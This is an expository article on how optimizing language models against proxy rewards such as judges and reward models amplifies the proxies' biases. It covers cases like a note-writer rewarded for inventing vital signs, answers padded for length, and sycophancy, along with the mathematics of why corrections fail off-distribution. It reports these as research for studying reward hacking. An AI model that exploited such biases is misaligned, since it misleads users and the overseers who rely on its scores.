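# How policy optimization moves into unlabeled regions where a proxy reward's biases go uncorrected

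## Proxy rewards, scarce true labels and a policy that changes

Policy optimization is a late stage in training a language model, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents and to imitate good answers that people wrote. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring system rates them, and the training algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. "Policy" is a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning about choosing actions that earn reward, and here it means the model seen as a probability distribution over responses. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual reason for adding this stage, which is that people often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write the ideal one.

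Developers want to train on the *true reward*, the score that an expert or a careful person would give for the quality of a response. These scores are too expensive to collect in bulk, so developers use a *proxy reward*, a score from another model that tracks expert opinion fairly well on the responses somebody has checked. They check the proxy on a small number of expert-scored responses, correct the errors they find, and train against the corrected version. But training changes which responses the model writes. The model can end up writing kinds of responses that the experts hardly saw, where nobody has corrected the proxy's bias toward, say, length or agreement with the user.

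### Why experts cannot score everything

A *true label* is one measurement of the true reward, either an expert's score for one response or an expert's verdict on which of two responses is better. Experts disagree, so a single label is a little uncertain. Labels are also slow and expensive to collect. In *ProMedical* (2026), a project on training medical models, licensed physicians took about 30 minutes to compare each pair of answers and check them against detailed criteria. At that rate, 10,000 comparisons would take 5,000 hours, or roughly two and a half years of full-time work for one physician. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a dataset of legal work, collected about 3,000 judgments from 51 lawyers and valued their time at $48,500. *Metric Match* (2026) reports that oncologists can cost up to $500 an hour.

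Two kinds of proxy take the experts' place. One is a *reward model*, which developers train on preference labels that record which of two responses to the same prompt people judged better. They take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score, and train it so that the difference between two responses' scores predicts which one people picked. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a large difference means people almost certainly picked the higher-scoring response. Adding ten points to every score would not change the predictions, since they depend only on the differences.

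A *judge* is a language model that developers simply prompt to score responses, often using a *rubric*, a written list of criteria such as "the note records the dose of each medication". Experts can write rubrics too, but this is also expensive. For HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical dialogues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, about ten per dialogue, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours on 3,108 rubrics, at about $29.50 per rubric, compared with $0.02 for one written by a model.

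Once a rubric exists, applying it automatically takes very little time. The plan for *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, allotted an hour of physicians' time to writing and reviewing each case, and an automated grader on one graphics processor then made about 7,300 judgments an hour. These rates aren't directly comparable, because writing a case is a bigger job than checking one criterion. Still, with a difference this large, automated graders do the scoring while experts spot-check the results.

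### The three-step protocol

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, set out the procedure that combines the two sources of scores:

1. Collect true labels on a small number of responses.
2. Use the labels to correct the proxy, for example by rewriting a judge's rubric or refitting a reward model.
3. Optimize the model against the corrected proxy.

In the researchers' experiment, a small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and a second model, Qwen3-8B, judged how complete the notes were. A stronger model then rewrote the judge's rubric after seeing eight labeled notes, and the researchers trained the note-writer against the revised judge. The larger model GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the "true" labels in place of physicians, who could not review thousands of notes.

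The *label distribution* is the distribution that the labeled responses in step one come from. It is usually that of the *base policy*, the model before optimization, because that is the model developers have. They fit the correction in step two on those responses and normally check it on similar ones. Step three then changes the model, so the responses that now matter come from the *optimized policy*, which did not exist when the experts scored the labeled responses. Developers therefore measure the correction on one distribution while the optimizer acts on another, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call the measurement-versus-optimization gap in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

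The judge's rubric rewarded clinical notes for documenting vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure, so it also rewarded notes that made them up. Only 1.6% of the base policy's notes contained three or more invented vital signs. A random batch of eight has about an 88% chance of including no such notes, and a rubric editor working from a batch without any would have no reason to change the criterion.

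Developers can narrow the gap by collecting new labels on the current model's outputs between rounds of training. These are *current-policy labels*, as opposed to *base-policy labels*. But each round requires another batch of annotations and another training run, the expense the proxy was meant to avoid.

### Systematic errors in judges and reward models

This matters because the proxy makes large errors on some inputs, and some of these errors follow surface features that any language model can easily produce. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a scoring bias as a systematic difference between the scores of two inputs that have the same facts and logic and differ only in such features.

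Length is the best-known case, and recent evidence on it is conflicting. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave judges pairs in which one response was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so the right verdict was a tie. Llama 3.3 70B picked the longer response 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly toward the shorter. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including those two, and found almost no relation between length and verdict, with a correlation below 0.011 for every judge.

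The difference is probably due partly to the responses. Norman and colleagues used the answers in an existing benchmark, while Soumik built pairs to isolate length. The studies also prompted the judges differently, so the responses may not explain all of it. Still, a bias can evidently be very small on one set of responses and large on another.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that several newer reward models penalize long answers, sometimes enough to score a short wrong answer above a long correct one, apparently because their developers curated the training data against verbosity. Adding a length penalty to such a model would make this bias worse.

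Formatting is a cleaner example. Soumik showed the judges pairs with identical content, one in markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type) and one in plain prose. Two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, though they judged only 30 of the pairs. Four of the five judges, all models from 2024 and 2025, chose it between 73% and 97% of the time.

A confident tone also earns reward. Fein and colleagues put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers and tested whether five reward models still scored them above wrong ones. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A response's description of itself can also raise its score. When Xu and colleagues left the answer unchanged but appended a statement that the response had undergone careful revision, the judge Llama-3.1-8B raised its average score by between 0.41 and 1.15 points on a ten-point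 scale, depending on the benchmark.

Reward models can also favor agreement with the user, or sycophancy. Fein and colleagues kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a message in which the user suggested a wrong one. The reward models preferred the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measured the same tendency by sampling 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt that contained a misconception. For a significant portion of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score.

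Newer judges avoid some of these errors but still make others. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, compared judges from 2024 and 2026 on the same prompts. The order of the two answers used to sway verdicts badly but hardly affects the 2026 judges. All five 2026 judges marked down a better answer when it contained padding. Emotional tone still affected their verdicts as much as before.

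The same study tested typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that outputs only a probability for each allowed verdict. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Some of that drop may be justified, since an emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear.

### Bias and noise

A proxy reward can be wrong because of noise or bias, but a policy can learn to exploit only the bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as the true reward plus a bias term plus noise. Noise is the part that changes when the judge gets the same prompt twice. It favors no particular kind of response, so it mostly cancels out over many samples, though it slows training. Bias favors responses with some property, so the policy can raise its score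 by producing more of that property.

To separate the two, Lukassen and colleagues count how often a verdict changes when they add an irrelevant cue and subtract how often it changes on a plain repeat. The subtraction matters because a very consistent judge can be a very biased one. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts every time, yet one answer slot won about 69% of the comparisons where an even-handed judge would have given it 50%. (Position bias at least does little harm in training, because a policy cannot choose its slot and developers can ask in both orders.)

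The distinction between random error and bias is somewhat less clear for reward models. A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so an error caused by limited training data never averages out and affects optimization as a bias would.

### How hard training pushes

Because developers know that the proxy is imperfect, the standard training objective includes a restraint. It rewards a high average score and subtracts a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the base policy. The penalty uses the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and so the method has the name *KL-regularized training*. A weak penalty lets the model chase the proxy hard. The symbol β stands for this *optimization pressure*, with the penalty weighted by 1/β, so that a larger β means more pressure. (Lamparth and colleagues use β for the inverse,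 as do some others.)

The objective has an exact solution, the *exponential tilt*. For a prompt x and a response y,

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)},$$

where π₀ is the base policy, r is the proxy reward, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Real training runs only approximate this, but the formula is close enough to reason with. If the score is the true reward plus a bias, the factor splits into one part for quality and one part for bias, and the same β drives both.

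Suppose that β is 4 and that the proxy scores the clinical notes with several invented vital signs one point higher than all the others, which it scores equally. Optimization would then multiply the odds of such notes by e⁴, or about 55, raising their share from 1.6% of the base policy's output to about 47% of the optimized policy's. Eight labels, or even eighty, drawn from the base policy would provide little information about nearly half of what the model now writes.

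*Coverage* is how well the label distribution represents the responses that the optimized policy will produce. The usual measure is a *density ratio*, the probability of a response after optimization divided by its probability under the label distribution. For the invented vital signs, the ratio is about 29, which is poor coverage. Theorists have formalized coverage as coefficients that bound how much true reward a training run can lose.

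### Where the problem was first stated

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in a paper on British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar form, that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Experiments on language models have since shown this effect: as optimization continues, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls and then falls, which researchers call *overoptimization*.

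The version of the problem with scarce labels dates from 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and others, posed the problem of scalable oversight, which is how to train a system well when people can evaluate its behavior only occasionally. One setting the paper proposed for studying this was semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the system is shown its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, though its designers care about all of them. Paul Christiano, a co-author, also described this setting in an essay that year. One natural approach was to train a predictor of the reward on the labeled attempts and apply it to the rest, which is roughly what a reward model does today.

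In the 2016 setting, the labels are for the system's current attempts and so keep up with it as it changes, whereas in the three-step protocol they remain limited to the kinds of outputs the base policy produced.

This raises the questions of why a correction that worked before optimization stops working afterward, and how well, and in what sense, the labels must cover the optimized policy's responses to prevent that. The evidence comes from theory, controlled experiments in which researchers know the true reward or plant the bias themselves, training runs against real proxies with results checked by people and independent judges, and cases from deployed models.

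## How optimization changes the link between surface features and quality

The exponential tilt gives an exact rule for which behaviors become more common under optimization. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derived this rule in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to explain why models often agree with mistaken users more after training on human preferences, but it holds for any behavior.

Fix a prompt, and let g(y) be 1 if the response y shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. (g can also be a quantity, such as a word count.) Under the tilt, the optimized policy's average of g equals the base policy's average of g times e^(βr), divided by Z. And Z is simply the base policy's average of e^(βr). Subtracting the base policy's own average of g leaves

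$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\;e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}.$$

Optimization makes a behavior more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with e^(βr) among the base policy's responses, meaning that the two tend to be high together. This condition doesn't depend on whether the behavior is good or whether it causes the high score.

For a yes-or-no behavior, the right-hand side simplifies to

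$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z},$$

where p is the share of base responses with the behavior, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among those responses, and m₀ is its average among the rest. Under weak pressure e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is about βp(1−p) times the difference between the two groups' average rewards. This is the *mean-gap condition*: for small enough β, the behavior spreads if the responses that show it score higher on average. Developers can check this before training, without any true labels, since it takes only samples from the base policy, the proxy, and a way to recognize the behavior.

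Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification effectively disappears when the base policy almost never shows the behavior, because the factor p(1−p) is then close to zero. This is right for a fixed β, but m₁ can grow exponentially with β while p stays the same. A rarer behavior therefore needs a larger β to be amplified, and only a probability of zero rules amplification out. If a behavior earns one extra point of reward, optimization brings it to half of all responses at β ≈ 3.5 when it starts at 3%, and at β ≈ 14 when it starts at one in a million.

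### A judge that is right about 97% of responses

Suppose that 3% of the base policy's responses are bad. The judge scores these +1, though their true reward is −1, and correctly scores the other 97%, which are good, 0.

At β = 4, the tilt multiplies the weight of each bad response by e⁴, or about 54.6. The bad responses then have a total weight of 0.03 × 54.6 = 1.64 against 0.97 for the good ones, so their share is 1.64/2.61, or about 63%. Optimizing the true reward with the same β would have multiplied their weight by e⁻⁴ and cut their share to about 0.06%. The average judge score rises from 0.03 to 0.63, so the training curve appears to show improvement, while the average true reward falls from −0.03 to −0.63.

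The share grows slowly at first, to 8% at β = 1 and 19% at β = 2. The small-β approximation gets the direction right but gives a share of only 15% at β = 4.

Developers can also use a proxy without training the model. In best-of-N, they sample N responses and keep the one with the highest score. Let U be the fraction of base responses that score no higher than a given response. That response outscores the other N − 1 samples with probability U^(N−1), so best-of-N multiplies its probability by N·U^(N−1), and the average of any behavior g changes by N times the covariance of g with U^(N−1). These formulas are exact if scores don't tie, whereas training only approximates the tilt. In the example, best-of-33 returns a bad response whenever at least one of the 33 is bad, which happens 63% of the time. But best-of-33 can make a response at most 33 times as likely as before, while the tilt has no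 such fixed cap.

The direction of the change can also reverse as β grows. Suppose 20% of the base policy's responses are bad and every good response scores 1. Of the bad responses, 99% score 0 and 1% score 3, for an average of 0.03. At β = 1, optimization halves the share of bad responses to 10%. The share then rises to 15% at β = 2, 51% at β = 3, and 88% at β = 4. This rise comes from the bad responses that score 3, which make up 0.2% of the base policy's output.

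The reversal happens because e^(βr) grows fastest for the highest scores, so group averages matter less as β rises. The paper's appendix covers the opposite case, in which a few very high-scoring good responses eventually dominate. Shapira and colleagues also prove that, at any β, the rate at which a behavior changes equals its covariance with the reward under the current policy. If a developer optimized lightly, saw the bad behavior decline and then optimized harder, the behavior would increase, contrary to what the first run suggested.

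The paper also derives the smallest correction that stops a behavior from growing. The correction subtracts (1/β)·ln(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every response with the behavior, or nothing if that number is negative. In the 3% example, the penalty is exactly 1, which cancels the judge's bonus and keeps the bad share at 3%.

When scores vary within a group, though, the right penalty depends on β. For the rare high scorers, it is 0 at β = 1, 0.47 at β = 3 and 0.85 at β = 4. The researchers did not test this correction in training. The correction also requires a detector that still recognizes the behavior while the policy trains against it, and they warn that the policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

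### Reward gaps in existing reward models

Shapira and colleagues scored the agreeing and correcting responses described in the previous section to find out how often real proxies favor the wrong group. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's earlier answer with "Are you sure?" than when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. It was similar across three open reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the reward models large developers often use.

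The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimization. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a different model from the one whose responses they had used to measure the gap. As N grew, the model agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap. The same model was also more sycophantic after training with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm).

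The 30% to 40% figure has two weaknesses. The researchers got the two kinds of response by instructing the model either to support the user or to put accuracy first. They acknowledge that the agreeing responses may therefore also have been more encouraging or more assertive, and that the reward models may have scored that style higher. The mix was also fixed at half and half, whereas p(1−p) would be much smaller than 1/4 for a model that seldom agrees with errors. The measurement shows which way optimization would push such a model but not how far.

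The gap comes from the raters. If a reward model fits their choices perfectly, the gap equals the average log-odds that they pick an agreeing response over a correcting one. This average can favor one kind of response even when raters choose the other more often. If nine in ten agreeing responses win 60% of their comparisons with correcting ones, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1%, raters choose agreement 54% of the time, but the reward model gives agreeing responses the lower average score.

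### Seeing a long answer and making an answer long

Invented vital signs are always bad, but longer answers often contain more information, and people may reasonably prefer them. Length is then a *spurious feature*, a property that correlates with quality in the labeled data without causing it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the usual account, in which training lengthens answers because length reliably raises the score, whether or not the answers become more helpful or accurate.

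This account relies on a distinction from the study of causality between seeing and doing. Length can be evidence that an answer is good, but lengthening an answer by restating its conclusion twice doesn't improve it. Statisticians write the probability of quality given an observed length as P(quality | length), and the probability when length is deliberately set as P(quality | do(length)). The two differ when something else affects both length and quality. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that reward hacking is a failure of this kind, in which the reward model learns an association from observed preferences and the policy then manipulates the surface feature.

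*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) places this failure among four types. In the *regressional* type, choosing the items with the highest measured value also selects for measurement error. In the *extremal* type, selection reaches extreme cases where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. In the *causal* type, someone intervenes on the measure or its causes and so changes how the measure relates to the goal. The paper's simplest causal example is a teacher who changes students' grades, so the grades no longer measure learning. In the *adversarial* type, another agent with different goals exploits the measure.

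In another of Manheim and Garrabrant's causal cases, a feature can stop indicating quality without quality getting worse. Suppose that informativeness makes answers both longer and better, and that training makes every answer as informative as it can be. Answers would be longer and better than before, but the remaining differences in length would have other causes, so length would no longer indicate quality. In their example, a teacher who trains general test-taking skills weakens the correlation between scores on two tests without necessarily making the students worse off.

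*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies the causal type to language models, again with informativeness as the common cause of length and quality. The reward model may learn to use length as a feature, and optimizing against it would then make answers longer but no better. The paper adds, however, that in its experiments this would look much like the regressional type, which occurs without any intervention. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the 2017 post that introduced the four types, Garrabrant notes that the causal type goes away if one only samples cases where the measure is already high, without acting to raise it.

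### An exact tilt only selects

By Garrabrant's test, the exponential tilt is sampling. If the reward depends only on length, any two answers to a prompt that have the same length get the same factor e^(βr), so their relative odds don't change. The optimized policy writes more long answers, but the mix of good and bad answers at each length is the same as under the base policy. A 300-word answer is therefore as good on average as it was before, and length is still as informative about quality.

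This differs from what happens when people respond to a rule. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) analyzes decisions such as loan approvals, in which applicants change their features to get a favorable outcome. If the features don't cause the outcome, these changes alter both how common each feature is and what it indicates, because an applicant who changes them is no more likely to repay. If the features do cause the outcome and are independent of its unobserved causes, the changes alter how common each feature is but not what it indicates.

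The tilt on length has the second effect even though length does not cause quality, because the tilt does not edit answers the way applicants edit themselves. It raises the probability of other answers that were already long, for whatever reasons the base policy's answers are long.

A simple case shows how little a length bias can cost under these conditions. Measure quality and length in standard deviations, let both follow normal (Gaussian) distributions, and let their correlation be 0.5. Tilting by a reward that is a weighted sum of the two moves their averages and leaves their spread and correlation alone. If the judge scores quality plus half of length, average quality rises by 1.25β and average length by β, at a KL divergence of 0.875β². An unbiased judge, which scores quality alone, raises quality by β and length by β/2, at a KL divergence of 0.5β². A fair comparison holds the KL divergence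 equal, here at 2:

| Reward | Gain in quality | Gain in length |
|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Quality plus half of length | 1.89 | 1.51 |
| Length alone | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Optimizing against the biased judge loses about 5.5% of the quality gain at any KL divergence. In general, the fraction of the gain kept equals the correlation between the score and true quality, which is 0.945 for this judge. Even rewarding length alone produces half the gain. Answers also get longer when optimized against the unbiased judge, so longer answers after training are not by themselves evidence of bias.

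Selection can still do a lot of damage. In the 3% example, the tilt only reweighted responses that the base policy already produced, but the judge's bonus went to a feature that accompanies bad responses, whereas length accompanies good ones.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a measure that equals the goal plus an error. It finds only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when the errors follow a normal distribution. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than huge successes, and the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the cases with the highest measured values.

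Answers may also improve with length only up to a point, perhaps 400 words, and then begin to ramble. Tilting the policy toward length would not change this relationship, but it would push answers past that point. This is the extremal type, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes as optimization leaving the range of typical outputs, where the relationship was observed. Labels from the base policy would reveal the decline only if they included enough very long answers.

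### Where training departs from selection

A training run that reached the exact tilt would only select among responses the original model could already produce. Real training adjusts the model's weights, which all prompts and responses share, in small steps. The steps make whatever change raises the score most easily, which may differ from the change the tilt would make.

The base policy's long answers are mostly long because they say more. Training can separate length from content by teaching the model a habit that lengthens any answer, such as closing with a summary or listing obvious caveats. This is probably much easier to learn than more facts. Once the model lengthens answers this way, P(quality | length) under the base policy no longer applies to what it writes.

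*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes *gaming*, which changes the score but not the true quality, from *improvement*, which changes both. In one of its examples, the decision rule uses only a feature that quality causes, the way skill leads a programmer to contribute to open-source projects. People still improve in response to this rule when changing the feature together with a real cause of quality is easier than changing the feature alone. The outcome therefore depends on how easy each change is as well as on what the rule measures.

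The same reasoning works in the Gaussian case. Length is the sum of a part that comes from quality and an unrelated remainder, padding. If training can add padding with a tenth of the effort that the KL divergence assigns to it, then at an equal total effort of 2, the biased judge now raises quality by 1.35, a third less than the unbiased judge's 2.00, and raises length by 4.7. The difference from before comes entirely from the easier padding, since the judge and its bias are the same.

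Early experiments on length show both outcomes. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (*A Long Way to Go*, 2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. On WebGPT, a set of questions with long answers, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). When the researchers compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained, against 27% and 53% on the other two datasets. Picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens, and the answers before and after training hardly overlapped in length. Training therefore lengthened answers well beyond what light selection reaches, but a large tilt could have done the same, so these figures don't prove that the model learned to pad.

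Singhal and colleagues also compared selection and training when the reward was length alone, or more precisely closeness to a generous target length. Simulated annotators, which were other language models, compared the results with answers from the starting model:

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest of eight samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |
| PPO on length, with KL penalty | 56% | 59% | 64% |
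| PPO on length, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |

*Share of comparisons won against the starting model. Stack consists of technical questions and RLCD of conversations.*

Choosing long answers hardly helped on two of the datasets. Training for length with a KL penalty helped on all three, even though the trained model's answers on WebGPT and RLCD were shorter than the selected ones. So the training must have changed more than length, apparently for the better. As in the example from Miller and colleagues, optimizing a feature that does not cause quality led to improvement. Without the penalty, about half of the benefit disappeared on WebGPT and nearly all of it on RLCD, although the answers were longer. The researchers hypothesize that the penalty steers the model away from repetitive text, which the starting model would rarely write, and toward more descriptive answers. The simulated annotators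 may have had their own length bias, so the win rates are better evidence for the contrast between methods than for the size of any improvement.

Shared weights also let training on one prompt change behavior on others. The tilt acts on each prompt separately, so a behavior that the base policy never shows on a prompt stays absent there at any β. In training, a habit such as padding that earns reward on open-ended questions can carry over to requests for a single number, where the base policy never pads its answers and the proxy may not reward padding.

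Training can reach responses that the base policy almost never gives. A small change in the weights that makes each sentence slightly more likely to repeat the last one can produce long loops of text whose probability under the base policy was practically zero. A strong KL penalty would discourage such loops, because each token that is improbable under the base policy adds to the penalty, but a weak one may not.

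Selection and padding therefore depend on different facts about a reward model. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) warn against measuring a reward model's sensitivity to a feature by comparing the average rewards of responses with and without it, because the two groups may differ in other ways. If the negative reviews in a dataset have more typos, a reward model that penalizes only typos will appear to penalize negativity. They instead have a language model rewrite each response to change only the feature, then rewrite the result to change it back. Comparing the rewards of the two rewrites cancels side effects that occur in both, such as corrected typos.

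The gap in average reward between responses with and without a feature is the wrong measure for explaining a reward model. But when the responses come from the base policy, that gap determines what weak selection amplifies. The change in reward when a response is rewritten to add the feature predicts how much a policy could gain by learning to add it to any answer. This difference may partly explain why the two studies of length bias in the previous section disagreed, since only Soumik's lengthened the answers. A judge can show no length bias among existing answers and still reward added length, and a policy that has learned to pad will exploit that.

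## Why a correction holds only where it was fitted

The simplest way to correct a judge is to measure its average error on the labeled responses and subtract it. In the example where the judge overrates 3% of the base policy's responses, it scores each bad response 2 points too high and the rest correctly, so its average error is 0.06. Subtracting 0.06 from every score makes the judge's average on base-policy responses equal the average true reward, −0.03. But optimization then produces the same policy as before, with 63% bad responses at β = 4. The offset multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, e^(−0.06β), which cancels when the tilt renormalizes the probabilities. A separate offset for each prompt would cancel too, because the tilt renormalizes each prompt on its own. (Multiplying all the scores by a constant does matter. Doubling them has the same effect as doubling β.)

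The offset is also the wrong size after optimization. The judge's average error on the optimized policy's responses is 1.26, about 21 times the average error estimated from the labels.

A correction changes the outcome of optimization only if it lowers some scores relative to others. Even then, it can fail after optimization for three reasons. The labeled data may include too few responses of the kind the policy moves toward. The correction may have a mathematical form that fits the labeled responses but is wrong for others. Or it may rely on a summary of each response, such as its length, whose relationship to quality changes as the policy changes.

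### Too few labels where the policy goes

A random sample of 50 labeled responses from the base policy has about a 22% chance (0.97⁵⁰) of containing no bad ones. Getting that chance below 5% takes 99 labels. Rarer errors are much easier to miss. The high-scoring bad responses from the earlier example make up 0.2% of the base policy's output, so a sample of 50 would contain none of them about 90% of the time.

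How much one bad example helps depends on how far the correction generalizes. If all the bad responses share an obvious trait, a rubric editor who sees one of them may be able to fix the judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyze the opposite extreme, in which each label corrects only the response it belongs to. If 100 equally likely bad responses together make up 3% of the output, a developer would have to label about 17,000 responses from the base policy, on average, to find them all. If the labels went only to bad responses, about 520 would be enough. Real corrections are somewhere between these extremes.

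Labels are usually scarcest among the highest-scoring responses, where accuracy matters most. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares a proxy that reverses the ranking of the best few percent of responses with one that reverses the ranking of the worst few percent. It concludes that overoptimization comes mainly from errors among the best responses, and that a proxy can guide training well if it ranks the good responses correctly.

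Very rare proxy errors may do less harm than the tilt implies. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that if a proxy is wrong only on responses the initial policy almost never gives, policy gradient training ends up close to where the true reward would have led. Policy gradient reinforces the responses the model samples, so it seldom reinforces a rare one, whereas the tilt affects rare responses without this lag.

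The two idealizations differ greatly for rare behaviors. If a behavior that earns one extra point starts at one in a million responses instead of 3%, it needs four times the β to reach half of all responses under the tilt. Under exact policy gradient, for a policy that chooses between just two responses, it needs about 25,000 times the training time.

Language models probably behave less safely than the theorem suggests, because shared weights let a trait spread even if each response that shows it is very improbable. A frequency of 3% is also too high for the theorem to help much.

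### A formula that fits the labels and fails beyond them

More labels don't help if the correction has the wrong form. Suppose the ideal answer is 400 words long and true reward is −(L − 4)², where L is the length in hundreds of words. The lengths of the base policy's answers are normally distributed, with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50. A developer fits a straight line to true labels on these answers. The best line adds 4 points per 100 words and explains 97% of the variation in true reward, so it would also fit fresh base-policy labels very well.

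Optimizing against this line moves the average length to 400 words at β = 2, which improves the average true reward. At β = 4 the average length is 600 words. The line now predicts a gain of 16 points, but the average true reward has returned to its starting value of −4.25. Labeling a million more base-policy answers would leave the line unchanged, since it is already the best line for those answers. The best line for answers around 600 words slopes down by 4 points per 100 words.

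Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make this argument for reward models. They assume that no setting of the model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. Training on base-policy labels finds the setting with the lowest error on the base policy's responses. Once the policy has moved, a different setting would generally have a lower error on its responses, and this gap does not vanish with unlimited labels. The usual procedure may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and training. (They propose reweighting the old labels to resemble the new policy's responses.)

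If some setting reproduced the preferences exactly, it would be the best one on every distribution, and this problem would not arise. In the length example, a developer who fitted a quadratic curve instead of a line could get the right answer for 600 words without any labels at that length.

### A summary that stops predicting quality

Many corrections use only a summary of the response, such as its length. A developer might subtract the judge's average error at each length. Suppose that half of the answers are short and half are long, and that 1% of the short answers and 5% of the long ones are bad, which makes 3% overall. The average error is then 0.02 for short answers and 0.10 for long ones. These corrections are accurate for the base policy, but at β = 4 they only reduce the share of bad responses from 63% to 60%.

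Length-based corrections fail because optimization also selects among answers of the same length, favoring those the judge overrates. The average error among long answers rises from 0.10 to 1.48. The constant offset fails for the same reason, since it treats all responses alike.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, give the general condition. Let S be the judge's score, X any other information such as length, and f(S, X) a prediction of the true label Y that a developer fitted on one policy's responses. For any other policy π′,

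$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[Y]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[f(S,X)]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\,Y-f(S,X)\,].$$

The predicted average for the new policy is correct exactly when the average residual under that policy is zero. This can fail even if the prompts are identical, because the new policy may write answers with the same score and length but different quality. Developers can test the condition by labeling a small sample of the new policy's responses. Passing the test shows only that the average is right, since errors in different groups can cancel.

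Landesberg and Narayan ran this test on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, with GPT-5 supplying the true labels. A calibration fitted on a base system also worked for a clone of it, a premium model and a version with a different prompt. It failed for a deliberately unhelpful system, whose answers it overrated by 0.31 on average, when the differences of interest between systems were about 0.02. So calibrations can still work after fairly ordinary changes of policy. But none of these systems had been trained against the judge, which is a harder test because such training pushes a system toward high scores.

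*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that methods for correcting a judge's bias typically assume that the calibration and test data have the same distribution. The paper relaxes this assumption by letting the share of good responses change while the judge's error rates on good and on bad responses stay the same. That is reasonable when the data differ only in their share of good responses, but optimization selects on the judge's score, which can change the error rates too. In the example with the 0.2% of high-scoring bad responses, the judge overrates 1% of the base policy's bad responses and 99.9% of the optimized policy's at β = 4.

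### Prediction-powered corrections

Statisticians have a more careful way to combine a few true labels with many cheap scores, called prediction-powered inference. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, adapt it to training language models. To estimate an average true reward, take n responses with both a true label h and a judge's score f, and a much larger number N of responses with only a judge's score. The estimate is

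$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}h(y_i)+\lambda\left(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(y'_j)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(y_i)\right).$$

Setting λ = 0 uses the true labels alone, λ = 1 gives the original prediction-powered estimate, and λ = N/(N + n) gives a version known as *doubly robust*. If the labeled and unlabeled responses come from the same distribution, the two judge averages in the brackets have the same expected value, so their difference is zero on average and the estimate is unbiased for any λ. The quality of the judge then affects only how precise the estimate is.

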